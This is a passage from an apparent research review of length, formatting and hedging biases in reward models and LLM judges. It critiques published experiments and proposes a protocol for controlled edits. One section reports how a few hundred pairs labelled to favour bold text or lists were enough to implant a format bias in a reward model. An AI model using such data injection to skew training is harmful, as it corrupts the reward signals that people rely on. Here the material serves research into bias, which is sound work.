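The effect of deleting a claim also depends on the claim. Deleting the first sentence would remove the explanation of why bread goes stale, while deleting the tip about toasting would be a small loss. Another way to shorten a response is to cut unnecessary words, but this original has almost none. Shortening can also remove hedges, which is a separate problem.

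LLM judges respond differently to added words and deleted content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which a language model had expanded a response without adding facts, along with pairs in which one version was cut short. Three judges favoured the expanded versions, with scores of +0.44, +0.40 and +0.24 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Claude scored −0.12. These four judges chose the complete response over the truncated one 88% to 100% of the time, so even the three that favoured padding could recognise missing content.

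If the scores are wins minus losses as a share of the 50 pairs, each has a standard error of about 0.13 or 0.14, and only the two highest are clearly different from zero. The expansion instruction also called for more "detail", which is hard to add without making new claims.

An older explanation of length bias makes a similar distinction. According to a summary in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), it divides a response's win rate into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does, and attributes most of the advantage of long responses to information mass. It measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. A false claim can be as unpredictable as a true one, so this measure can't replace a list of checked claims.

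### The exercise example in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe their length edit as adding redundant phrases to a concise answer, but their sample edit does more than that. It expands a 10-word answer with three claims, "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress," to 41 words.

| Original | Longer version | Off-target change |
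|---|---|---|
| Regular exercise | Aerobic exercise such as jogging or cycling | Names activities |
| No duration | At least 30 minutes daily | Adds a specific amount |
| Improves cardiovascular health | People "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" | Adds a hedge and technical language |
| Strengthens muscles | "muscular fortification through resistance training" | Adds technical language and a method |
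| Reduces stress | "notable reductions in cortisol levels" | Replaces a feeling with a hormone |

If a reward model preferred the longer version, that would not show that the model rewards length. It might have rewarded the 30-minute figure, which is useful to someone planning a routine, or the technical terms.

If raters preferred the original, they may have been reacting to the jargon "muscular fortification" rather than to length. In the same audit, raters strongly disliked jargon when it was the target factor. They might have chosen an equally long version in plain English.

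In the audit, the reward models chose the longer version more often than raters did, and they chose the version with more jargon more often by a similar margin. If many of the length edits also added jargon, the two gaps could partly reflect the same disagreement.

The sample illustrates the factor and may not be typical of the 100 pairs that raters saw. GPT-4o rewrote each response twice for those pairs, under almost the same loose instruction that Reber and colleagues used, so it could have added claims when lengthening a response and deleted them when shortening it. Bharadwaj and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check by counting the claims in both versions.

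### A study that edits length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) created one set of edits that changed length but not content and another that changed content but not length. They then used both to retrain reward models (*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, AAAI 2026).

They started with a public collection of 699,000 preference pairs and kept those in which the preferred response was clearly longer, apart from the most extreme cases. From these they drew 50,000 pairs and had GPT-4o-mini edit the responses:

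- **Same content, different length.** GPT-4o-mini added or removed filler sentences, redundant phrases and repeated points, paraphrased the text, or changed its format. The aim was to match the length of the other response in the pair. This produced about 474,000 edited pairs.
- **Different content, same length.** GPT-4o-mini removed important details, elaborated on points, substituted other facts, or turned figurative language into literal statements and vice versa. This produced about 471,000 edited pairs.

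#### How they labelled the pairs

Kim and colleagues discarded the original preference labels and scored the responses with a reward model. For example, the model might give a long response A 2.0 points and a short response B 1.5. GPT-4o-mini then shortens A to about B's length. If the shortened version scores 1.2, the preference has flipped, which they take as evidence that A originally won because of its length. They tried several edits for each pair and called the pair length-biased if more than half of the comparisons flipped. By this test, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%, were length-biased.

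They added the flipped comparisons to the training data, so in this example the new label would favour B over the shortened A. When an edit changed the content, the label favoured the original response over the altered one. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

No rater judged the edited pairs. It is unclear what the scores represent, because the paper names OpenLLaMA-3B as the reward model that produced them but elsewhere uses that name for a language model with no preference training.

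Even with a good reward model, a flip could have causes other than length. In the example, A led by only half a point, so an awkward paraphrase or a lost fact could have reversed the result. A placebo rewrite of A at its original length would have shown how often rewriting alone causes a flip.

#### Problems with the edits

Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove edits that had changed the wrong thing, but they trained it on the edits themselves. They labelled every length edit as having the same meaning as the original and every content edit as having a different one. If GPT-4o-mini deleted a fact while shortening a response, the edit was still labelled as having the same meaning. The classifier rejected only about 1% of the edits, which could mean that the edits were good or that it had learned to recognise the two types of instruction.

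The printed examples suggest that some length edits changed more than length. The original is a short reply about a musician's albums. One edit adds that the albums' sales show his "enduring popularity and influence", though the original never mentions influence. Another also changes the format, turning the reply into bullet points with exclamation marks.

The labels on the content edits can also be wrong. One edit names two hit singles and their albums, which arguably improves the reply. The labelling rule, as described, would still mark the edited reply as worse than the original, which could teach a reward model to penalise useful detail.

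The length control was also loose. Kim and colleagues divided lengths into five ranges and treated two responses as equally long if they fell into the same range. The middle range runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one response could have twice as many tokens as another and still count as equally long.

#### Results

The table compares a reward model before and after full retraining on the edited pairs. The first row uses pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred the much shorter response. In the RewardBench tests, the model has to choose the better of two responses, and in RewardBench 2 the best of four.

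| Test | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, shorter response preferred | 50% | 24.9% | 49.3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 50% | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 50% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, safety | 50% | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 50% | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 25% | 36.4% | 46.1% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 25% | 35.0% | 24.4% |

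Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining reduced length bias without harming general performance. The first row shows that the strong preference for longer responses disappeared. But after retraining, the model was within three points of guessing on all five two-way tests, including easy chat comparisons that it previously handled fairly well. This would happen if the model had lost its length bias, but also if it had lost most of its ability to tell good responses from bad ones. The factuality result is the best evidence that it kept some of that ability.

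They also used the reward models to train language models with reinforcement learning, and tested these models on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The language model trained with the original reward model won 28.5% of comparisons. Two models trained with retrained reward models won 30.7% and 32.6%, with answers about half as long.

AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the opponent's. The increase was much larger by this measure, from 19.0% to 36.1% with one retrained reward model and 37.2% with the other. The main text and the appendix differ on which reward model produced which figure, but the two figures are close enough that this hardly matters.

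The plain win rate is the more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on a regression. Answers half as long did at least as well, so much of the original length was probably unnecessary. But a reward model that simply scored short answers higher might have had a similar effect, so this doesn't show that separating length from content was responsible. A model trained with ODIN, an earlier method for reducing length bias, also gave short answers but won only 11.3% of comparisons. That suggests brevity alone isn't enough, but the ODIN model was trained with different software and settings.

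### The dispute over length bias

Length became a major concern in 2023, when Singhal and colleagues tested a reward that depended only on response length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that this reward reproduced most of the improvement that reinforcement learning from human feedback had brought over training on example answers alone. This was strong evidence that apparent gains in quality could come from length. But a model rewarded for longer answers may add facts as well as words, so the result doesn't show that the gains came from padding.

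Later work found that correcting for length made automatic evaluations more accurate. According to the same summary, length control raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Another correction, which removed the part of a reward score predictable from length, raised the average RewardBench score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Both corrections can also remove credit for useful claims, because they adjust for everything that tends to accompany length.

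Reber and colleagues usually found much smaller effects of length with double rewriting than by comparing averages, so they suggested that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of the simpler method.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found statistically significant length biases in all five reward models they tested. They used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length, and a longer version of the correct one. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the longer versions 477. They compared how often each reward model scored the correct answer higher than the incorrect one before and after the correct answer was lengthened. Without a length bias, the two rates should be equal.

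An older reward model based on DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the correct and incorrect answers were similar in length, but it usually chose the correct answer once that answer was lengthened. Several newer models chose the correct answer less often when it was lengthened. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

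These findings are less contradictory than they look, because the studies used different models and edits:

| Source | Models | Longer version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | Open reward models from 2024 or earlier | Reddit answers and film reviews, rewritten twice by GPT-4o | Usually a much smaller effect than the difference in averages |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection | Chatbot answers, rewritten twice by GPT-4o | Reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and raters in 33.7% |
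| Kim and colleagues | One small reward model | Responses with filler, repetition or a new format, rewritten once | Preferences flipped in 47% of pairs |
| Fein and colleagues | One older and four newer reward models | Correct mathematical solutions, rewritten once by a small Llama model | The older model favoured length, and several newer ones penalised it |
| *Judging the Judges* | Five LLM judges | Responses expanded without new facts | Three judges favoured the expansion and Claude slightly disfavoured it |

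Reber and colleagues argue that comparing averages exaggerates the effect of length, though length may still have some effect. Fein and colleagues' results for one model support this argument. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, the scores of a Llama-based Skywork model correlated positively with length (0.27). Yet the same model was one of the newer ones that penalised verbosity when the content was held roughly constant. The correlation alone would suggest that the model rewarded length.

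The penalty that Fein and colleagues measured is also open to question, because it may reflect the small Llama model's writing as well as length. The correct answers nearly tripled in length, so the model probably added explanations, some of which could have been confused or wrong. Fein and colleagues checked the short solutions before the rewrite, but a correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the added steps make sense. They compared the originals with a single rewrite and had no placebo to separate the two effects.

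As of 2026, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that reward models favour long answers. Some older models probably do, and several newer ones may have the opposite bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues and Fein and colleagues tested similarly named Skywork reward models, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, but the two belong to different generations and were trained on different data. To settle the dispute, someone would have to test the old and new models on the same edited pairs and count the claims in each version.

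### A protocol for length edits

1. **List the claims before editing.** For the bread answer, the list is that starch crystallisation makes bread stale, that freezing slows it, and that toasting partly reverses it. A language model can draft the lists, but a person should check a sample. Each list should record numbers, names and hedges exactly, because "may reduce stress" and "reduces stress" are different claims.

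2. **Choose the type of edit and a length ratio.** A target such as twice the original word count, give or take 5%, is stricter than the ranges that Kim and colleagues used. The version with added words and the version with added claims should have the same target, so that they can be compared at equal length.

3. **Give the editor the list.** For added words, the instruction should forbid new facts, examples, reasons, numbers, technical terms, hedges and formatting. It should also rule out phrases like "it is important to note", which add emphasis. For added claims, the experimenter should choose true and relevant claims in advance, and for deletions, the exact claims to remove. Reber and colleagues also had to tell GPT-4o to rewrite responses phrased as questions instead of answering them.

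4. **Make a new list from each edited version.** Whoever makes it, whether a person or a different language model, should not see the original. After adding words, the two lists should match. After adding or deleting claims, they should differ only in the chosen claims.

5. **Reject every edit whose list is wrong.** The experimenter can try again a fixed number of times and then drop the response. Dense technical answers may fail more often because they are hard to pad without explaining something, so the results should state how many responses were dropped and of what kind.

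6. **Report each effect separately.** The invented scores below show why. The last version deletes the claim about toasting and then pads the text back to 20 words: "The reason that bread goes stale is that its starch crystallises. If you freeze the loaf, freezing slows this process."

| Version | Words | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Words added | 40 | 3 | 0.7 |
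| Claims added | 40 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Claim deleted | 13 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Claim deleted, then words added | 20 | 2 | 0.4 |

Adding words without adding claims lowers the score by 0.3 points. At equal length, adding three claims raises it by 1.2, and removing one lowers it by 0.6. An experimenter who only asked for a longer answer and received the version with six claims would report that doubling the length adds 0.9 points. A developer might then try to stop the reward model from encouraging padding, even though it already penalises padding and rewards information.

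The original in this table should be a placebo rewrite with the same claims and about the same length. It is also worth padding a sample in two ways, once with filler phrases and once with repetition. If the scores differ, the experimenter should report the two effects separately instead of averaging them.

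## Editing format

A script can strip the bold from an answer without changing a word, so some format edits avoid the main difficulty of length edits. Others, such as turning an argument into a list, can change the content as much as any rewrite.

### Rules and rewrites

Fixed rules also work well for removing headings and emojis. Adding bold is harder because someone has to decide which words to emphasize. Some removals have side effects. Stripping the hash signs from a Markdown heading leaves a stray fragment such as "Explanation:", and deleting a link removes a source the reader could have checked.

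Turning prose into a list usually requires rewriting. The sample edit that Bharadwaj and colleagues print is an easy case, because the original sentence already lists three benefits of exercise and the edit only numbers them. An argument is harder to convert. Suppose a user asks when to water the garden. Bold marks the words whose meaning the list version loses:

> Morning is the best time to water. Evening watering loses less water to evaporation, **but** it leaves the foliage wet overnight, **which encourages** fungal disease. **If you use** drip irrigation, **though**, the foliage stays dry, **so evening is just as good**.

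> - Best time to water: morning
> - Evening watering: less evaporation, wet foliage overnight, fungal disease
> - Drip irrigation: dry foliage

In the prose, "but" showed that the disadvantage outweighs the advantage, and "which encourages" linked the wet foliage to the disease. The list omits the last clause, which was advice. If raters preferred the prose, they might have done so because it included the advice, not because they disliked the list layout.

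A third version helps separate the effect of layout from the effect of shortening. A script puts each original sentence on its own bulleted line and changes nothing else. Suppose a reward model gives the prose 1.0 points, the bulleted sentences 1.3 and the shortened list 1.1. The layout then adds 0.3 points, and shortening subtracts 0.2. Comparing only the prose with the shortened list would show only their combined effect of 0.1.

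Published edits lose content in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer about the last word anyone will ever say. In one scenario the word is "Oops", and the next sentence explains that a scientist says it after realising a mistake too late. The version with bold labels and a numbered list drops that sentence. GPT-4 preferred a competing answer to the plain version, but it ranked the formatted version above that same answer despite the missing sentence.

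### Raw and rendered text

A reward model receives raw Markdown, in which a bold phrase looks `**like this**`, while a rater usually sees the phrase rendered in bold. Bolding a phrase therefore adds four characters to the model's input and changes the emphasis the rater sees. If the rating website doesn't render Markdown, the rater also sees the asterisks and may find them distracting.

The difference is larger for tables and links. A raw table is a block of vertical bars and hyphens that most people would struggle to read. A rendered link shows only a clickable phrase, while the model also receives the web address, which may include the name of a well-known newspaper. Exclamation marks look the same in both forms.

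An edit can also fail in only the raw text or only the rendered text. If a script deletes the hyphens from a list and keeps the single line breaks, the model still receives separate lines, but many Markdown renderers will show the rater one paragraph. An experimenter should check both forms and report which one the raters saw.

An experimenter can measure the effect of rendering by showing rendered pairs to one group of raters and raw pairs to another. Suppose raters choose the version with bold text in 70% of rendered pairs and 40% of raw ones. If the chatbot's users will see rendered text, the reward model should match the 70% rate, even though its input is raw text.

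### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is an early test that varies correctness and style separately. Its 1,327 prompts cover general knowledge, programming, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has three versions. The original is detailed and uses Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. The choice of length and Markdown as style features follows Chatbot Arena, which uses regression to adjust its rankings for both.

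The table gives the average length of the correct answers in tokens.

| Domain | Concise | Detailed, plain | Detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 319 | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 |

The two detailed versions of an answer, one in plain text and one in Markdown, should differ only in format. The concise version differs from the detailed plain version in length and content, and from the Markdown version in length, content and format.

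Even the two detailed versions differ in content as well as format. GPT-4o was told to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but the Markdown versions of the safety answers are more than twice as long as the plain ones. Markdown symbols probably account for only part of that difference. In a printed answer about Schrödinger's cat, the plain version omits the Markdown version's description of the box, the radioactive atom and the poison. In a programming answer, GPT-4o deleted the comments that explained the code, perhaps because Python comments and Markdown headings both start with a hash sign. A script that handled code separately would have avoided both losses.

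The benchmark compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Easy:** the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Hard:** the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

The reward model with the best overall average in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the correct answer in 89.0% of easy comparisons, 74.7% of normal ones and 46.6% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. This is strong evidence that style affected its choices, but not that Markdown did, because only one of the three hard comparisons, plain text against Markdown, comes close to isolating format. In chat, another pairs a correct answer of about 40 tokens with an incorrect one of about 489, so length varies too.

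A high score on the hard comparisons can also reflect the opposite bias, a preference for simpler answers. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct seems to have had this bias. It had the highest hard score of the 20 models in the main results, 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on the easy comparisons. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of comparison.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) retested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the hard comparisons. Its averages weight every pair equally, whereas the 2024 results weight the four domains equally. The last column recalculates the scores with equal domain weights.

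| Reward model | Equal weight per pair | Equal weight per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 54.9% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 46.0% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 37.8% |
| Average | 52.5% | 46.0% |

The weighting matters because a third of the pairs are about safety, where the five models average 84.7%. Only a tenth are chat, where they average 26.1%, choosing the wrong answer about three times out of four. Without the recalculation, InternLM2-7B-Reward would appear to have risen from 45.1% in 2024 to 58.3%, although it is the same model. The small Skywork model, the newest of the five, seems to improve on its larger predecessor, which scored 46.6%. Larger recent models may do better still.

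### The experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*

Zhang and colleagues studied seven patterns: length, bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They tested each of the last six by removing it from responses that contained it, which gave 200 edited pairs per pattern. The table shows how often an LLM judge and three reward models preferred the version with the pattern, with ties counted as half.

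| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every pattern, but the reward models' preferences varied by pattern. FsfairX nearly always preferred bold and usually rejected emojis. OffsetBias, the corrected version of FsfairX, had a weaker preference for bold and a stronger one for lists, although its developers had not targeted format.

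GPT-4 Turbo's preference for lists is also less uniform than the table suggests. It called a tie in 53% of the list pairs, chose the list in 44.5% and chose the plain version in 2.5%. (These counts, from the appendix, give a figure of 71% rather than 75.8%.)

No people judged these edited pairs, so the results show what affects the models' judgments but not whether those judgments are wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people don't share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, but that comparison uses unedited responses. In Chatbot Arena votes, for example, 0.73% of preferred responses and 0.62% of the others contained emojis. Such small differences could easily come from other properties of the responses.

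#### Injecting a bias

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a reward model acquires a format bias. They started with 71,600 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the pattern under study. Then they added a few edited pairs, always labelling the version with the pattern as better, and trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Edited pairs added | Approximate number | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
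|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | Not tested | 79.5% |

A few hundred pairs were enough because each pair gave the reward model almost nothing to learn from except the pattern. Zhang and colleagues had also deleted all the natural examples, so nothing else in the training data contradicted these pairs. In an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected responses, 500 pairs might have a smaller effect. The test pairs also came from the same editing process as the added pairs, which makes a large effect more likely.

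The claim that less than 1% of the data was enough is better supported for bold than for lists. The percentages appear to be shares of the original 71,600 pairs rather than of the pairs left after deletion. Bold is rare in UltraFeedback, so deleting the pairs with bold barely changed the total. Lists are common, and in a later experiment, deleting every pair with bold or lists removed 57% of the data. The 500 list pairs may therefore have made up more than 1% of what remained.

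The bias can spread to language models trained on the reward model's scores. Zhang and colleagues gave a reward model both biases and used it to train a language model over three rounds, with new answers from the model in each round. The share of answers with bold rose from 0.4% to 26.9%, and the share with lists from 27.0% to 55.6%. The added pairs may not explain all of this, because another group trained the same starting model with a reward model built without those pairs, and it used bold in 41.5% of its answers.

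### A check with natural votes

Results from edited pairs could depend on how the editor writes. As a check, Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from a public collection of about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, without rewriting anything. They kept pairs that met three conditions:

- The conversation was in English, had a single turn, contained no code and had a clear winner.
- One response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown.
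- The voter chose the other response.

They sampled 1,000 pairs from these. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the voter before and after Liu, Miao and colleagues applied a correction.

| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 50.7% | 69.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% | 45.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% | 39.7% |
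| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 56.1% |
| Average | 32.8% | 50.8% |

Before the correction, four of the five models usually scored the longer response higher when the voter had preferred the shorter one. Clumsy rewriting can't explain this, because nobody rewrote the responses. The small Skywork model had the best hard score on RM-Bench but the second-worst score here, so a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

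The selection rules combine length and Markdown, so some pairs may have equal amounts of Markdown and differ only in length. The responses in a pair can also differ in accuracy, tone and everything else that a controlled edit is meant to hold fixed.

Selecting pairs by the vote itself causes a more serious distortion. Suppose one person votes on each of 1,000 pairs, and in every pair 70% of people would prefer the longer response. About 300 votes will go to the shorter response, and only those 300 pairs can enter the test. A reward model that always agreed with the majority would score 0%. In real data, only some of the selected votes match the majority preference, so even that model would score below 100%.

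A score of 32.8% therefore doesn't measure the size of the bias. A model that always chose the shorter response would get every pair right, as it would on the length split of PreferenceHack. A better test would add similar pairs in which the voter chose the longer response.

#### How the correction works

The correction, BiasReducer, changes only w, the weights of the reward model's final scoring layer. Liu, Miao and colleagues first look for a direction C in the internal state that varies with a property such as length or formatting. They then reduce the weights along that direction:

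w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

With λ = 1, movement along C no longer changes the score. With λ = 0.5, it changes the score half as much as before. λ is chosen separately for each property, with a limit on how much accuracy the reward model may lose on held-out preference pairs.

The directions come from training a small network on natural differences between responses and on controlled rewrites. One dimension of the network represents changes that all the rewrites share, which serves a similar purpose to a placebo rewrite.

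The 18-point improvement on Arena-StyleConflict could partly reflect a new preference for short, plain answers. A training experiment is better evidence that the correction helps. A Qwen language model trained with the corrected Mistral reward model gave answers averaging 285 words, compared with 331 when trained with the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29. A Llama model's answers became 27 words shorter, and their rating hardly changed. Since several corrections can act together, neither result separates the effects of format and length.

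### When structure helps the reader

Structure can make an answer more useful, as numbered steps do in a recipe. Someone choosing between three phones can compare their prices and weights more quickly in a table than in prose, so a reward model should score the table higher.

In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models' 89.5% skew towards structure was close to the raters' own, so there was little bias to correct. After the team retrained the models to disfavour structure, the models' disagreement with raters rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though with so few pairs the increase could be due to chance.

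Their single-sentence questions may not represent other tasks. A list can break up an argument, as in the watering example, and would seem cold in a condolence message. An experimenter should therefore sort the prompts by task before comparing reward models with raters. One useful criterion, from Bharadwaj and colleagues' prompt for labelling training data, is whether the user explicitly or implicitly asks for a list.

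Suppose 90% of the prompts ask for instructions and 10% ask for an argument. Raters choose the list in 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, while a reward model chooses it in 90% of both. The overall figures are nearly the same, 88.5% for the raters and 90% for the reward model, but on arguments the reward model chooses the list three times as often as the raters do.

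## Editing hedging

Editing hedging, unlike removing bold text, always changes the wording and usually changes what the sentence claims. An experimenter therefore has to decide in advance which changes in meaning count as changes in hedging.

### Kinds of hedge

Suppose a response says, "The bridge opened in 1932." An editor can hedge it in four ways:

| Kind of hedge | Edited version |
|---|---|
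| Marker on one claim | The bridge probably opened in 1932. |
| First-person statement | I'm not sure, but I think the bridge opened in 1932. |
| Numerical probability | There is a 70% chance that the bridge opened in 1932. |
| General disclaimer | The bridge opened in 1932. I can make mistakes, so please check important facts. |

A disclaimer about the whole response also covers claims that are certain, so it doesn't help the reader decide which claim to check. A percentage is the most exact hedge. If a model attaches "70%" to 100 claims, about 70 of them should be true. An editor who replaces "probably" with a percentage has to invent the number, so the experimenter should supply it.

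Hedges also vary in strength. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prompts a language model to write 50 versions of one answer, ten at each of five levels of confidence. All 50 are supposed to convey the same core answer, but at the lowest level the model must also decline to reply. Such a reply has no core answer, so an experimenter could use only the four higher levels.

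Vagueness is a different factor from hedging. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" leaves out the year but expresses no doubt about the decade. If the bridge opened in 1934, that sentence is true, while "The bridge probably opened in 1932" still gives the wrong year. An editor told to make a response "less certain" could either add a hedge or remove the year, so the instruction should require keeping the year.

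### Keeping the answer the same

Adding "probably" changes what a sentence asserts, but an editor can still keep the answer the same. To check this, the experimenter ignores the hedge and compares the rest with the original, as in the earlier check on claims. If the original is "The bridge opened in 1932", then "The bridge probably opened in 1932" passes, but "The bridge probably opened in the 1930s" fails because it also makes the date less precise.

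After the edit, the answer must also remain the writer's best guess. "It seems unlikely that the bridge opened in 1932" contains the right date but presents it as probably wrong.

Some uses of "may" are not hedges in this sense. In the earlier example of a drug that "may make you drowsy", "may" means that the drug makes some patients drowsy, and a writer can be completely sure of that. The editor should leave these uses unchanged.

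### Crossing hedging with correctness

To find out whether a reward model treats hedges sensibly, an experimenter needs wrong answers as well as correct ones. If the bridge opened in 1932, the four versions are "1932" and "1923", each with and without "probably". The invented scores below come from two reward models:

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 1 |
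| Wrong, hedged | 0 | −3 |
| Wrong, plain | −2 | −2 |

Both models subtract 1 point when the correct answer is hedged, so a test with only correct answers would not distinguish them. When the wrong answer is hedged, Model B also subtracts 1 point, but Model A adds 2, which means that Model A penalises misplaced confidence.

One number summarises the four scores:

(correct plain − correct hedged) − (wrong plain − wrong hedged).

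The difference is 1 − (−2) = 3 for Model A and 1 − 1 = 0 for Model B. It should be positive for a good evaluator, because a good evaluator should reward confidence more when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

The wrong answer should differ from the correct one in a single fact, and both should receive the same hedge. Hedges also add words, so a useful placebo is an opening of similar length that expresses no doubt, such as "To answer your question about the bridge, it opened in 1932."

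A wrong answer should gain from a hedge if the experimenter asks which response is better, but the hedge should make no difference if the experimenter asks only whether the answer is correct.

### EMBER, an early test of LLM judges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that uses the stricter standard. It tests whether judges can assess correctness while ignoring "strengtheners", such as "I am confident", and "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure". EMBER uses the 20 most common phrases of each type from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which collected them from language model output. GPT-4o inserted the phrases without changing the rest of the answer, and people checked the results.

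The question-answering set has 2,000 answers by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Each judge sees a reference answer and decides whether the model's answer is correct. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's 844 correct answers.

| Judge | Plain | Strengthener | Weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
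| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Adding weakeners (hedging phrases) made Llama-3-8B, acting as a judge, reject more answers, both correct and incorrect. It rejected about half of the correct answers, while its accuracy on GPT-4's wrong answers rose from 46.8% to 87.2%. Testing only wrong answers would therefore make the judge appear to have improved.

Some of the weakeners do more than hedge. "Seems unlikely" makes up 6.7% of them and normally signals disbelief. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up 10.3%, and a judge could reasonably read it as a failure to answer, though one printed example uses the phrase but then names a character. A test restricted to "probably" and "I think" might have found smaller effects.

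The instruction-following set has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response. The judge picks the correct one, and the results average over both orders. Four of the nine combinations of phrases match the crossed design:

| Judge | Neither hedged | Only correct hedged | Only wrong hedged | Both hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 87.2% |
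| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 93.1% |

The Bradley–Terry formula converts these percentages into rough score differences. For GPT-4o, a hedge lowers the score by about 0.6 points whether the answer is correct or wrong. For Llama-3-8B, it lowers the score by about 1.3 points on a correct answer and 1.6 on a wrong one. The two reductions are also similar for Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so these four judges behaved much like Model B. Only GPT-4 Turbo penalised hedges clearly less on wrong answers than on correct ones.

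In a separate comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding weakeners to GPT-4o's responses lowered that to 22.8%. Warning the judges that such phrases might be deceptive, or having them reason step by step, reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

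The researchers also gave 100 of the questions to people, with three people judging each version. Accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with weakeners. The judges had the reference answer and only had to check for a match. Their results show that people can ignore hedges when they already know the answer, but people asking a chatbot a question rarely know it.

### Five reward models and one hedge

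Fein and colleagues ran a larger test on the same five reward models they used in their study of length. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" for correct and incorrect answers to about 27,000 questions. The questions came from four datasets covering school mathematics, exams in 57 subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Ideally, a reward model would score correct plain answers highest, followed by correct hedged answers, wrong hedged answers and wrong plain answers, as Model A does.

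The first two columns below average the four datasets with equal weight. The last column shows how far accuracy at choosing the correct answer fell when hedging was added to that answer but not to the wrong one.

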